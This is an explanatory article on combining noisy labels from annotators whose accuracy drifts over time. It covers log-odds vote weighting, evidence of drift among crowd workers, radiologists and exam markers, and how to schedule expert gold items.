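# Combining labels from non-expert annotators whose reliability changes over time, with a small set of expert labels

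## The labelling problem and the best way to combine votes

Label aggregation is the task of inferring each item's true class from several labels, any of which may be wrong. It is needed when correct labels cost too much to collect for every item, as in medical imaging, text moderation, astronomy and the preparation of training data for machine learning. The usual approach is to collect many cheap labels from people or programs of uncertain skill, have experts label a small part of the same items, and use the expert labels to decide how far to trust the rest. The mathematics of voters with unequal skill grew out of Condorcet's 1785 essay on majority decisions, and most of it assumes that each voter's skill is fixed. In practice, people's accuracy can change as they tire or learn, and a program's accuracy can change when it is given items unlike those it was designed for.

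*Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling* (Duggan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes one example, a project to label 2,384 short lung ultrasound clips from emergency patients. Each clip was labelled for B-lines, bright streaks that indicate congestion in the lung, as none, discrete or confluent. Six specialists labelled 393 of the clips. Members of the public labelled the whole set through a phone app on which they compete at medical labelling for small cash prizes, and 426 users supplied 99,238 opinions in about six days. The app scored each user on the last 50 clips for which it had a label to compare with, and discarded any vote made while the user's score was below 80%. About a third of the votes remained. On 198 test clips, the majority of the remaining votes matched the specialists' majority 87.9% of the time, while the individual specialists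 matched it between 77% and 91% of the time.

### Annotators, gold items and drift

An annotator is any person or system that labels items and can be wrong. The app's users were annotators, and so are trained models and hand-written rules. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, uses the same mathematics for all of them. A gold item is one that an expert has labelled. By convention, the expert's label is treated as true, even though experts can disagree. The six ultrasound specialists were unanimous on barely half of the test clips, and where they split evenly, a random tie-break decided the "true" label.

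Accuracy, written p, is the probability that an annotator correctly labels an item drawn from the mix of items at time t. *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues, 2023) uses the same definition. Accuracy depends as much on the mix of items as on the annotator. In the paper's example, a program that separates cats from dogs by the presence of a tail is useless while every animal has one, but becomes informative when tailless bulldogs start to appear, even though the program has not changed.

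A confusion matrix shows which mistakes an annotator makes, which a single accuracy figure does not. For each true class, it gives the probability that the annotator chooses each label. In a yes/no task, two numbers are enough to specify it: sensitivity (the chance of a "yes" when the truth is yes) and specificity (the chance of a "no" when the truth is no). An annotator with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 60% is right 75% of the time when the two classes are equally common, but 66% of the time when only a fifth of the items are yes, even though the confusion matrix is the same.

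Drift is a change over time in an annotator's accuracy or confusion matrix. Time usually means an item's position in the sequence, such as the t-th image of a session or the t-th case of a working day, as in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026). Annotators can improve as well as decline. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) cites studies in which non-experts got better as they labelled, and the average user of the ultrasound app rose to about 80% agreement with the specialists after about 75 test clips.

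Conditional independence is the assumption that, given the true class, one annotator's error carries no information about another's. Under this assumption, two good annotators will still agree most of the time, but they will not tend to fail on the same items. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, assumed it for radiologists who read scans, but conceded in a footnote that it is not true in general. Almost every radiologist recognises an advanced cancer, so correct answers cluster on the easy cases, and errors presumably cluster on the hard ones.

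### Two sources of information about an annotator

Nobody knows an annotator's accuracy at the start. One way to estimate it is to count how often the annotator's labels match the expert labels on the gold items. This measures accuracy directly, as long as the expert labels are right and the gold items resemble the others. But there are few gold items, and an annotator whose true accuracy is 75% could easily score anything from 58% to 92% on 25 of them by luck.

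The other source is agreement with other annotators, which is plentiful because every item with two labels contributes. If errors are conditionally independent and each annotator is equally accurate on both classes, two annotators with accuracies p and q agree with probability pq + (1−p)(1−q). The rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement is (2p−1)(2q−1), the form that Mazzetto and colleagues use. Three annotators form three pairs, which give three equations in three unknowns, enough to solve for all the accuracies without any gold items. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) describes an older and cruder way to correct a true-false exam without an answer key, which scores each person by how often they side with the majority.

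Judging annotators by their agreement has two weaknesses that judging them by gold items avoids. First, agreement rates stay the same if every accuracy p is replaced by 1−p, so we cannot tell from votes alone whether a group is competent or is wrong as often as a competent group is right. Mazzetto and colleagues rule out the latter by assuming that every annotator beats chance, but a handful of gold items would be enough to check. Second, several annotators can make the same mistake on an item for the same reason, which raises their agreement and makes them look more accurate than they are.

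The ultrasound app's running score used both 195 of the expert-labelled clips and clips where the better users had already reached a consensus. On test clips that the specialists called discrete B-lines, the crowd's majority label matched theirs only half the time. If the same was true of the clips that no specialist saw, users would have lost marks for labelling those clips as a specialist would.

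Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, compared two ways to combine gold items, whose answers are known, with crowd estimates of quantities such as prices. One scores annotators on the gold items alone and then combines their answers on the rest. The other scores the annotators and estimates the answers together, using all the data. The Dawid-Skene model of 1979 does the same for class labels and is usually fitted with expectation-maximisation (EM). Fitting everything together can be much more efficient when the model's assumptions hold, but it may do badly when they fail.

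### The log-odds rule

Suppose, though, that the accuracies are known. For a yes/no task with equally common classes, equally costly errors and conditionally independent annotators, the best way to combine the votes has been settled for decades. Give each annotator the weight

w = ln(p / (1−p)),

add the weights of those who vote yes, subtract the weights of those who vote no, and answer yes if the total is positive. The standard reference is Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, although Grofman and colleagues list earlier appearances of the theorem, among them a 1961 dissertation on making digital circuits reliable.

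The proof is short. An annotator with accuracy p votes yes with probability p if the truth is yes, and with probability 1−p if the truth is no. A yes vote therefore multiplies the odds in favour of yes by p/(1−p), and a no vote divides them by the same amount. Conditional independence is what allows us to multiply these factors across annotators. The odds start at one to one because the classes are equally common, so after all the votes

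odds of yes = (product of p/(1−p) over the yes voters) ÷ (product of p/(1−p) over the no voters).

The logarithm of this is the weighted total. Given these votes, yes is the more probable answer if the total is positive, and no is if it is negative. Since the rule picks the more probable answer for every pattern of votes, no other rule can be right more often overall. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) points out that this result also follows from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a theorem on the best test between two hypotheses.

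The weights rise steeply with accuracy. An annotator with 55% accuracy gets a weight of 0.20, compared with 1.10 at 75% and 2.94 at 95%, so one annotator at 95% counts as much as almost fifteen at 55%. The weight is zero at 50% and negative below that, where a vote counts as evidence for the opposite answer.

Grofman and colleagues give an example with five voters, two who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right just under 88% of the time, slightly less often than either of the best two alone. The log-odds weights reach 93%, because the two strong voters decide when they agree and the three weak ones break the tie when they do not. Another of their examples bears more directly on drift, because a ten-point change in one voter's accuracy changes how much every vote counts. With accuracies of 55%, 60% and 70%, the third voter's weight exceeds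 the other two combined, so the best rule is to follow that voter and ignore the others. If the first voter's accuracy rises to 65%, the best rule becomes a simple majority.

Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, proved a version of the rule for classes that are not equally common and correct answers that are not equally valuable. It adds two constants to the total, the log-odds of yes before any vote and the logarithm of the ratio between the gains from getting a yes and a no right. If only a fifth of the items are yes and the gains are equal, the total starts at ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, and it takes yes votes from at least two annotators who are each 75% accurate to overcome that. When sensitivity and specificity differ, a yes vote and a no vote from the same person carry different amounts of evidence, so the full confusion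 matrix replaces p. With more than two classes, the rule is still to choose the class that is most probable given the votes.

All of this depends on having the right p. Grofman and colleagues state their theorem for accuracies that are "stable and independent", but the proof does not require stability. It treats one item at a time, so it needs each annotator's accuracy on that item at the time of the vote. Mazzetto and colleagues accordingly write the weight as ln(p(t)/(1−p(t))), with a new value at every step. Berend and Kontorovich observe that the 1982 result does not address what to do when p is only an estimate.

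### A running example

As an example, three annotators label 1,000 yes/no items in order, and the two classes are equally common. Experts have labelled 50 of the items. Annotator A is right 95% of the time on the first 500 items and 55% of the time on the last 500. B and C are right 75% of the time throughout. Each annotator is equally accurate on both classes, and their errors are conditionally independent.

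Majority vote is right whenever at least two of the three are right. The probabilities are:

| Who is right | Items 1–500 | Items 501–1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.95 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5344 | 0.55 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.3094 |
| A and just one of B and C | 0.95 × 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.3563 | 0.55 × 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.2063 |
| B and C but not A | 0.05 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.0281 | 0.45 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.2531 |
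| Majority vote (sum of the rows above) | 0.9188, or 91.9% | 0.7688, or 76.9% |
| A alone | 0.95 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0594 | 0.55 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0344 |

With the best weights, A has a weight of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 in the first half, while B and C have ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 each, or 2.20 together. Because A outweighs B and C combined, the best rule is to copy A, which is right 95.0% of the time. This rule differs from majority vote only on items where B and C both disagree with A. Items where they disagree and A is right make up 5.9% of the total, and those where A is wrong make up 2.8%, so copying A gains 3.1 points over majority vote. In the second half, A's weight drops to ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20, so B and C decide the label whenever they agree, and A only breaks their ties. This is the same rule as majority vote, so both methods score 76.9%.

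Over the whole run, the best weights get 85.9% of the items right and majority vote gets 84.4%, a modest gap. Using the wrong weights can do much more harm. Carrying the first-half weights into the second half means continuing to copy A, which gets only 55.0% of those items right and produces about 109 more wrong labels than majority vote would. Weights based on average accuracy over the whole run are safer but no better than majority vote, because A, B and C all average 75% and so get equal weights.

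Both the expert labels and the agreement between annotators show the change in A. If the experts label every twentieth item, A will match about 24 of the 25 expert labels in the first half and about 14 of 25 in the second. A and B agree on 72.5% of items in the first half and 52.5% in the second, while B and C agree on 62.5% in both halves, which suggests that A is the one who changed.

### What the estimates are for

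Finding the right label for each item, estimating each annotator's reliability, and deciding whom to ask next are goals that are easy to confuse. They call for different methods because different errors matter for each.

Rough estimates of the annotators' accuracies are enough if only the labels are needed. In the example, A outweighs B and C only when A's accuracy is above 90%, so every estimate between 50% and 90% leads to the same labels. A small error near 90% can change which rule is used, but the two rules are almost equally good there. The harm comes from large errors that cross the 90% threshold, such as estimating 95% when the true accuracy is 55%.

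Someone who has to pay, retrain or dismiss annotators needs to know how accurate each one is. An annotator at 85% and one at 55% would produce the same final labels when combined with B and C, but it would make no sense to treat them alike. Raykar and colleagues accordingly treat each annotator's reliability as a separate question from how to learn from the labels. A method that produces good final labels may still estimate the annotators' accuracies poorly.

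Deciding whom to ask requires predicting each annotator's reliability, because the choice comes before the vote. Mou and colleagues study a classifier that can hand items over to a fallible person. The optimal rule is to do so when the person's chance of being right on that item, at that time, is at least as high as the classifier's. Uncertainty about the annotator's reliability also matters. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) selects workers by their results on a few control questions, ten in its main simulation, using a criterion that penalises noisy reliability estimates.

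Asking the right person can greatly reduce the number of votes needed. Asking only A in the first half of the example and only B in the second yields 850 correct labels on average from 1,000 votes, while majority vote yields 844 from 3,000. But this plan requires knowing when to switch, and it removes much of the evidence for deciding that. With one vote per item, there are no other votes to compare it with, and at item 501 A's record is still 95% over 500 items. Mou and colleagues face the same difficulty in their setting, where the system can observe whether the person was right only on the items it handed over.

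## How much annotators' reliability changes in practice

A few real annotators become much less accurate partway through a job, as annotator A does in the running example. Most people's accuracy rises or falls by only a few percentage points, and what looks like tiredness sometimes has another explanation.

### Crowd workers within a session

CIFAR-10H contains labels from 2,571 crowd workers for 10,000 small photographs, each showing one of ten kinds of object, such as a cat or a truck. It records each worker's answers in the order they were given. Each worker labelled 200 images, with ten attention checks mixed in, and average accuracy was 94.9%. Mou and colleagues compared each worker's first 100 images with the last 100 and found 18 workers whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points. Nine of the 18 had passed the attention checks, which required a score of 75%.

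Chance alone would produce some falls of this size. If every worker had a constant accuracy of 94.9%, the difference between the two halves would have a standard deviation of about 3.1 points. About one worker in 2,700 would then fall by 11 points or more, so we should expect roughly one such fall in the whole dataset. The chance is higher for weaker workers, at about 1 in 150 for someone with a constant accuracy of 90% and 1 in 30 for someone at 80%. A few dozen weak workers could therefore explain one or two more of the 18 falls, but probably not most of them. Mou and colleagues counted only the falls. The number of workers who rose by more than 10 points would also help, because chance produces as many rises as falls.

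The workers' accuracy curves are better evidence of changing reliability than the count. Several workers went from nearly perfect to mostly wrong within a few dozen images, which would almost never happen if their accuracy were constant. Other workers stayed accurate on the same images, so harder images were not the cause. But a few of the 18 were only about 10% accurate for most of the session, the rate expected from random guessing among ten classes. They had probably never tried, and even a method that assumes fixed accuracy would give them little weight.

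Pay can change the quality of work too. Yin and Chen (2016), in *Predicting Crowd Work Quality under Monetary Interventions*, studied 600 workers who each did nine or ten tasks in a row, either solving word puzzles, classifying butterflies or finding typing errors. Some tasks carried a bonus of 5 or 10 cents for good work. The most useful predictor of a worker's performance on the next task was that worker's average so far. A model that let quality drift from task to task predicted no better than this average. Adding the bonuses to the drift model raised its share of correct predictions by two to four percentage points. Ten tasks are probably too few for much fatigue to build up, but the result suggests that changing the pay can cause some of the drift.

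### Crowd workers over months

Over longer periods, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, found that workers were remarkably steady. They analysed three jobs that ran for three to nine months on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They scored each worker against the majority verdict of other workers, which agreed with their own judgement on 98.2% of a sample of 1,000 items. Their main results are for workers who completed at least 100 tasks:

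| Job | Workers with 100 or more tasks | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end | Average change per worker, up or down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing parts of images | 657 of 2,674 | 97.9% | 96.6% | 3.3 points |
| Writing questions and answers about images | 128 of 2,179 | 88.4% | 87.5% | 3.1 points |
| Checking those questions and answers | 177 of 3,913 | 88.1% | 89.0% | 3.1 points |

The group averages changed by about one point. Individual workers changed by about three points, some of which must be due to chance, but the rises and falls largely cancelled out.

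Hata and colleagues then tried to predict the accuracy of question writers in the last tenth of their tasks from their first five tasks. The average error was 3.4 points, compared with 6.9 points for a guess that everyone would perform at the group average. This result supports screening workers early, but the five tasks included about 70 questions with answers, since each task asked for 14. Even if a worker's accuracy never changed, chance in a sample of 70 would produce an average error of about three points, so the predictions were almost as accurate as a sample of that size allows.

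Using the first 200 tasks instead of the first five reduced the error only to 3.0 points. Luck matters much less in a sample that large, so much of the remaining error probably reflects real change. A model that allowed for a short learning period at the start reduced the error to 1.4 points. That figure understates the error, however, because for workers who stopped soon after 200 tasks, the first 200 include some or all of the last tenth of their tasks.

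Some of the workers' habits changed even though their accuracy did not. Workers who checked answers sped up from 4.5 seconds per item to under 3.4. Image descriptions became more repetitive, and about 7% of the people writing them relied on stock phrases that would suit almost any picture. Because these phrases were still true, the loss of effort did not lower the accuracy score.

In *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded that workers' abilities change over time. Their dataset, NetEaseCrowd, holds six million timestamped labels from 2,413 workers, collected over about six months on a commercial platform in China. The platform releases tasks in sets, and workers finish each set within a short period such as a day. A worker's accuracy on one set sometimes differed from their overall accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.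 For two workers with over 50,000 labels each, accuracy on one set was moderately correlated with accuracy on the next few, which suggests that good and bad spells lasted longer than one set. Most of the aggregation methods they tried also did slightly better when fitted to each set separately.

The workers themselves may not have changed. The sets called for different skills, from comparing gestures to classifying text, and the same person could be good at one and poor at another. Someone who labelled only a few items in a set could also be far from their usual accuracy by chance. A change in accuracy caused by a change of task still counts as drift, though, and the weights should change with it.

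### Radiologists

During the Second World War, radar operators were found to miss more aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch, and psychologists have studied this decline in laboratories ever since. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, counted 608 studies of it, but only four that looked at people doing their real jobs.

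Mou and colleagues cite a large change among 197 radiologists who read mammograms. Their specificity was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning, which means about 11 more false alarms per 100 healthy women. These figures come from *Effect of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues, 2020) and probably don't show a decline in the same people. *Reading Mammograms?* (Diagnostic Imaging, 2020) describes how the radiologists took a test of 60 mammograms in two-hour blocks at conference workshops. There were 197 sets of readings, one for each radiologist, so each apparently took the test only once, and the early and late figures come from different people.

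The pattern also doesn't look like fatigue. Specificity returned to 81.39% between 2 and 4 p.m., then fell to 73.95% after 4 p.m. The investigators ruled out fatigue because the sessions did not resemble a full working day. The time of day may have had an effect, but so may differences between the people who came at different hours, other than experience and training, which the analysis adjusted for.

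Taylor-Phillips and colleagues studied 360 expert readers who examined mammograms from more than a million women in the English screening programme. The readers set their own pace and chose their own breaks. At the start of a session, they recalled 4.66% of women for further tests. By the 100th case without a break of at least 20 minutes, they recalled 3.69%, and by the 200th, 3.24%. They also sped up, from 74 seconds per case to 55. The drop in recalls was mostly due to fewer false alarms, and the share of cancers detected did not change significantly.

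The order of the cases does not explain the fall in recalls, because in one arm of the trial two experts read the same batch in opposite orders and both recalled fewer women as they went on. But the study cannot rule out some loss of detection, since its margin of error over 200 cases runs from a fall of about a fifth in the odds of detecting a cancer to a slight rise. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also describe a Norwegian study of 148 radiologists in which, over the first 100 cases, the cancer detection rate fell by about 5% and false alarms fell by 19%.

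Their explanation for both results is that readers gradually demand stronger evidence before they say yes, so specificity rises and sensitivity stays the same or falls a little. Because only about one woman in 100 had cancer, overall accuracy would rise even if the readers missed a few more cancers. Accuracy alone would show only an improvement, so it is worth tracking the confusion matrix when one class is rare.

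Other studies have found that performance does get worse over a shift. AuntMinnie's *CT interpretation errors more common after hours* describes a study of 32 radiology fellows who read 10,090 body scans. Errors serious enough to affect a patient's care rose from 1.1% in the morning to 2.6% in the afternoon, and from 2.5% in the evening to 3.7% after midnight. About two thirds of the fellows did worse at night.

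How reliability changes over time seems to depend on the annotator's experience. A press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2022) reports that less experienced radiologists called back more women when they read 3D mammograms later in the day, while those with more than five years' experience did not. Alshabibi (2022), in *Factors Causing Variability When Reading Mammograms*, had ten radiologists read a test set without breaks. The experienced ones improved towards the end, while the less experienced ones got worse. Ten people are too few to establish much, but if the pattern is real, averaging over both groups would hide it.

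### Exam markers

Exam boards routinely measure drift with gold items. *Which is better one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers* explains that senior examiners mark a small number of scripts in advance, and the board inserts these at random intervals into each marker's allocation. The markers do not know which scripts these are, so they cannot take extra care over them.

*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) used the same kind of check on 1,329 raters who scored short English answers from school tests in spring 2017. About one answer in twenty already had an expert score, which gave 644,670 comparisons. On a scale from 0 to 2, the raters differed from the experts by 0.15 points on average. As a group, they became neither more nor less accurate over the weeks of scoring, but individual raters' accuracy varied significantly from day to day. The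 paper cites Leckie and Baird (2011), who also found that individual markers of an English essay varied significantly over time.

These raters had all passed a qualifying test, and supervisors rechecked the work of raters whose results looked doubtful. This may have stopped some declines early, so unmonitored raters could well be less stable.

Drift can also make markers more accurate. *Changes in the severity of marking* followed markers of an English writing exam through five checks. Most of the changes were not statistically significant, but on the shorter writing task, new markers had become half a mark more lenient by the fifth check, and experienced markers a quarter of a mark more lenient. Both groups had started too severe, so the drift brought them closer to the true marks.

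Annotators' reliability seems to change little from one year to the next. *Marking consistency metrics* describes marking consistency in England as relatively stable between 2013 and 2017. In Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, essay scoring became slightly more severe on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. Together, these shifts changed a student's result by less than one point on tests with score ranges of more than 400 points.

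### The shapes of drift

Annotators usually improve early on. Hata and colleagues noticed that many workers improved over their first few tasks and then levelled off, and the ultrasound app's users also got better with practice. People may also need to warm up again each day. Among the less experienced radiologists in Alshabibi's thesis, those who had been awake for less than two hours found fewer lesions than those awake for eight to ten.

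Fatigue builds up over hours and rest partly removes it, so accuracy can repeatedly decline and recover. Mou and colleagues describe a study by Vosshenrich and colleagues (2021) of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, which measured how closely each draft matched the final version after review by senior staff. The match got worse over each working day and improved around midday, but the midday recovery was weaker towards the end of the week. Similarity between two texts is only a rough guide to accuracy. Mou and colleagues used the pattern to simulate a tiring radiologist when studying a system that hands cases to people. They first scaled the pattern to cover the range of real radiologists' accuracy, but the variation was still too small to change which cases the system should hand over, so they amplified the swings within each day by a further factor of three to six.

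The mammogram readers' standards of evidence also followed a sawtooth pattern, changing gradually during a session and shifting back after a break. They recalled about 5% of women at the start of the day's first session and about 4.7% when they resumed after breaks of 20 minutes or more, so these breaks only partly restored their morning standard.

Sudden carelessness is different because it comes without warning signs in the worker's earlier labels. One CIFAR-10H worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply, which Mou and colleagues interpret as a loss of interest. This is the closest real case to annotator A. Another worker dropped to about 15% accuracy around images 100 to 120 and then returned to the original level. That worker still passed nine of the ten attention checks, so a short lapse can easily fall between checks.

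Comparing halves is also a poor way to find lapses. It caught this one because the bad stretch fell in the second half. If the lapse had been centred on image 100, accuracy would have fallen equally in both halves and the worker would have looked stable. The 18 workers, 0.7% of the total, are therefore only those whose accuracy differed between halves, and the share whose accuracy changed at some point could be higher.

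### Why some studies find drift and others do not

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, partly because average reliability can stay stable while individual annotators' reliability changes. If 18 of the 2,571 CIFAR-10H workers each lost 20 points, the group's average would fall by only 0.14 points. In the exam-marking study, the same raters showed both a stable average and significant variation from day to day.

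The studies also cover different lengths of time. Hata and colleagues tracked each worker from the first task to the last, which could include weeks of work and many breaks. On that scale, a worker who became less reliable in the third hour of every session but recovered by the next day could appear steady. A study of a single session would detect that decline but not a change over three months.

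How stable workers appear also depends on who stays in the data. The jobs that Hata and colleagues studied were open only to workers in the United States with an approval rating of at least 95%, and the stability results describe the minority who completed 100 tasks. In a separate experiment, they told some workers that they would be paid only if they got 96% of recent attention checks right, and showed them their scores. Of 267 such workers, 200 stopped working once their score dropped below the threshold, which took only two mistakes in the last 30 checks. When people who start to do badly leave, those who remain look stable. In contrast, each CIFAR-10H worker in the analysis labelled a full 200 images, so workers who lost interest partway through are still in the data.

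Hata and colleagues suggest that requesters can use fewer gold items once they have identified good workers, because those workers' quality hardly changes. That is reasonable for the typical worker they studied. If accuracy falls from 88% to 85%, the log-odds weight falls only from 1.99 to 1.73, which will rarely change a final label. But a worker whose accuracy collapses as annotator A's does should lose almost all their weight, and a requester who stopped checking after a good start would miss the drop.

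## Deciding how many items experts label, and when

In the running example, the timing of the expert labels matters more than the method used to analyse them. The table compares three ways to use the 50 gold items, ignoring random variation from small samples for now.

| Use of the 50 gold items | Resulting rule | Items 1–500 | Items 501–1,000 | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at the start | Copy A throughout | 95.0% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
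| Spread evenly, one estimate per annotator | Majority vote throughout | 91.9% | 76.9% | 84.4% |
| Spread evenly, a separate estimate for each half | Copy A, then majority vote | 95.0% | 76.9% | 85.9% |

If experts label all 50 items at the start, A's estimated accuracy stays at 95% and A always outvotes B and C. The combined labels then score 10.9 points lower than they would with weights that follow A's change in accuracy. Spreading the same 50 expert labels over the run recovers 9.4 of those points, even if the requester pools the results and never notices that A changed.

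Front-loading does this much harm because A starts well. If A had begun at 55% and risen to 95%, early checks would have given A a small weight, and the result would have been majority vote throughout, at 84.4%. If nobody's accuracy changes, timing doesn't affect the estimates, and early checks expose bad annotators before they have done much work.

### Early and periodic checks on real workers

In *Modeling Temporal Crowd Work Quality with Limited Supervision*, Jung and Lease (2015) compared the two kinds of timing on 49 crowd workers, who gave an average of 134 labels each on whether web pages were relevant to search queries. For each worker, they trained a model to predict whether the next label would be right, using the worker's behaviour and record on gold items. Every version of the model learned from gold answers to the worker's first ten items. The "initial" version then used its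 remaining gold items immediately, while the "periodic" version spaced them evenly over the rest of the worker's labels.

They also tried to learn from the labels that had no gold answer. They gave the model two training examples for each of these labels, one marked right and one marked wrong, each weighted by a cautious estimate of how likely it was. These "soft labels" counted for less the longer it had been since the last gold item, with weights falling as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The table shows how often the predictions were correct.

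| Gold items per worker | Initial | Periodic | Initial, with soft labels | Periodic, with soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 56.1% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 61.8% |
| 20 | 59.6% | 61.3% | 63.5% | 64.3% |
| 25 | 64.3% | 64.4% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| 45 | 73.8% | 74.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| 60 | 75.2% | 75.9% | 79.8% | 79.1% |

Periodic checks were significantly better than initial checks with 15 or 20 gold items, but there was no real difference with 25 or more. Soft labels helped more than the timing of the checks did, and with soft labels, initial checks did slightly better with 45 or more gold items. A model that had gold answers for every label reached 80.7%, the upper limit for this approach.

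The task was to predict whether a worker's next label would be right, not to combine several workers' labels, so the 2.5-point gain in prediction is weak evidence of how many final labels would improve. The experiment supports periodic checks when gold items are scarce, though even 15 gold items were 11% of the average worker's labels, over twice the share in the running example. Jung and Lease also found that periodic checks helped most for workers whose records were least steady.

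### How large a change gold items can reveal

Spreading the gold items leaves fewer in each period, which limits the changes they can show. Suppose experts label n random items in each half, and an annotator's true accuracy is p₁ in the first half and p₂ in the second. The standard error of the measured difference, which is its typical error due to chance, is

√( (p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)) / n ).

With 25 gold items per half, A's fall from 95% to 55% is 3.7 standard errors, which would almost never happen by chance. A fall from 85% to 75% is only 0.9 standard errors, and a test at the 5% significance level would detect it about one time in seven.

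To detect a fall 80% of the time at the 5% level, each half needs about

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)) / (p₁−p₂)²

gold items. The factor 7.85 comes from the choice of 80% and 5%.

| Fall in accuracy | Gold items needed per half |
|---|---|
| 95% to 55% | 15 |
| 85% to 65% | 70 |
| 85% to 75% | 250 |
| 88% to 85% | 2,000 |

In the running example, detecting a fall from 85% to 75% would take 500 expert labels, half the dataset. A three-point change, typical of the long-term workers that Hata and colleagues studied, is too small to detect on almost any budget.

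Failing to detect a drop in A's accuracy from 85% to 75% would not affect the final labels, because the best rule for combining the annotators' labels is the same at both accuracies. But 50 gold items are too few to decide whether to retrain or dismiss an annotator over such a drop.

These sample sizes are for a single comparison between two periods chosen in advance. Repeating the test after every gold item makes a false alarm more likely. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, studied AI models that score the output of other AI systems and may score differently after their provider updates them. In simulated runs with no change, a test at the 5% significance level, repeated at every gold item, raised a false alarm 75% of the time on one dataset and 67% on another.

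Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the scoring has changed. If the scoring has not changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the winnings ever reach ten times the original stake is at most one in ten, however often anyone checks the total. Crossing a threshold like this is therefore good evidence of a change.

Li's experiments also show that detecting a small change can take many checks. A real version update shifted the model's average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the model rescored one of 50 human-labelled items after every 20 items of work, Li's method detected the update in only 7% of runs. When the model rescored one of 200 such items after every five, the method detected the update in every run on one dataset and 83% of runs on the other. This design suits programs, which can score the same item many times without remembering their last answer,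 but people would need new gold items.

### How many control questions each worker needs

Gold items also take up annotators' time, because a worker who answers a question with a known answer is not labelling a new item. In a large crowd, workers can spend more time on gold items in total than experts do, because requesters can give one expert-labelled item to any number of workers.

Liu and colleagues calculated the best balance for workers who each answer ℓ questions, of which k are gold. In their simplest model, workers estimate quantities such as prices, and each worker has a constant bias plus random noise. If the requester estimates the biases from the gold items alone and then corrects for them, the average squared error of the final estimates is proportional to

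(1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k).

Adding gold items reduces the numerator because it improves the bias estimates, but it also reduces the denominator because fewer answers remain for the other items. The best number of gold items, k, is close to √ℓ, where ℓ is the number of questions a worker answers. That is about 10 gold items for a worker who answers 100 questions and 20 for one who answers 400. If workers also differ in how noisy they are, the best number rises to about √(3ℓ), or 17 gold items for a worker who answers 100 questions.

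Estimating the workers' biases and the answers together takes fewer gold items. If each worker answers ℓ questions and n items have unknown answers, each worker needs roughly ℓ/√n gold items, or about three when ℓ is 100 and n is 1,000. But when Liu and colleagues simulated biased workers and fitted a model that assumed no bias, the best number of gold items rose to almost half of all questions, and the joint method did worse than scoring workers on gold items alone. On real data, the rules predicted the best number well for football forecasts. Their predictions were too low for price estimates, but using too few gold items there increased the error only slightly.

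Both rules assume constant reliability. A rough way to allow for drift is to treat each stable period as a separate job. Under the square-root rule, a worker who answers 1,000 questions with constant reliability needs about 32 gold items. If the worker's reliability is stable for only 100 questions at a time, the ten periods need about 10 gold items each, or 100 in total.

The number also depends on how much can be learned from the non-expert votes alone. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (Braylan, Marabella and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which gold items were particularly useful when each item had few labels, and an argument that gold items are essential when annotators are unreliable or systematically biased.

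### Adaptive testing

Many requesters make a fixed 10–30% of every worker's questions gold. *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld, 2016) describes three research teams that used 13%, 20% and 30% for the same kind of task without explaining how they chose the figure. A requester who uses a fixed share tests a worker with a long perfect record as often as one who has just made three mistakes.

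Bragg and colleagues wrote a program that chooses, before each question, whether to give the worker a gold item, give an ordinary item or dismiss the worker. In their model, each worker is either skilled or unskilled. All workers start out diligent, but after each question they have a small chance of lapsing permanently into random guessing. The program uses the worker's answers to gold items to update the probability of each combination of skill and diligence, then takes the action with the highest expected long-term reward. Correct labels add to the reward and wrong ones reduce it, with a penalty that depends on how accurate the requester wants the labels to be.

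The resulting policy tests new workers at the start and then makes about one in every six questions a gold item, with extra tests after a wrong answer. If workers never lapse, testing only at the start is best. In simulations, the adaptive policy clearly outperformed using a fixed 20% of gold items.

The policy also did better on three sets of answers from real workers. On one set, its labels were 90.8% accurate, compared with 87.5% for a single block of tests at the start, even though it collected about 240 fewer labels. But these data did not include the order of the answers, so Bragg and colleagues shuffled them and set the chance of a lapse to zero. The gains on real workers therefore came from better screening, and only the simulations tested whether the policy can catch lapses.

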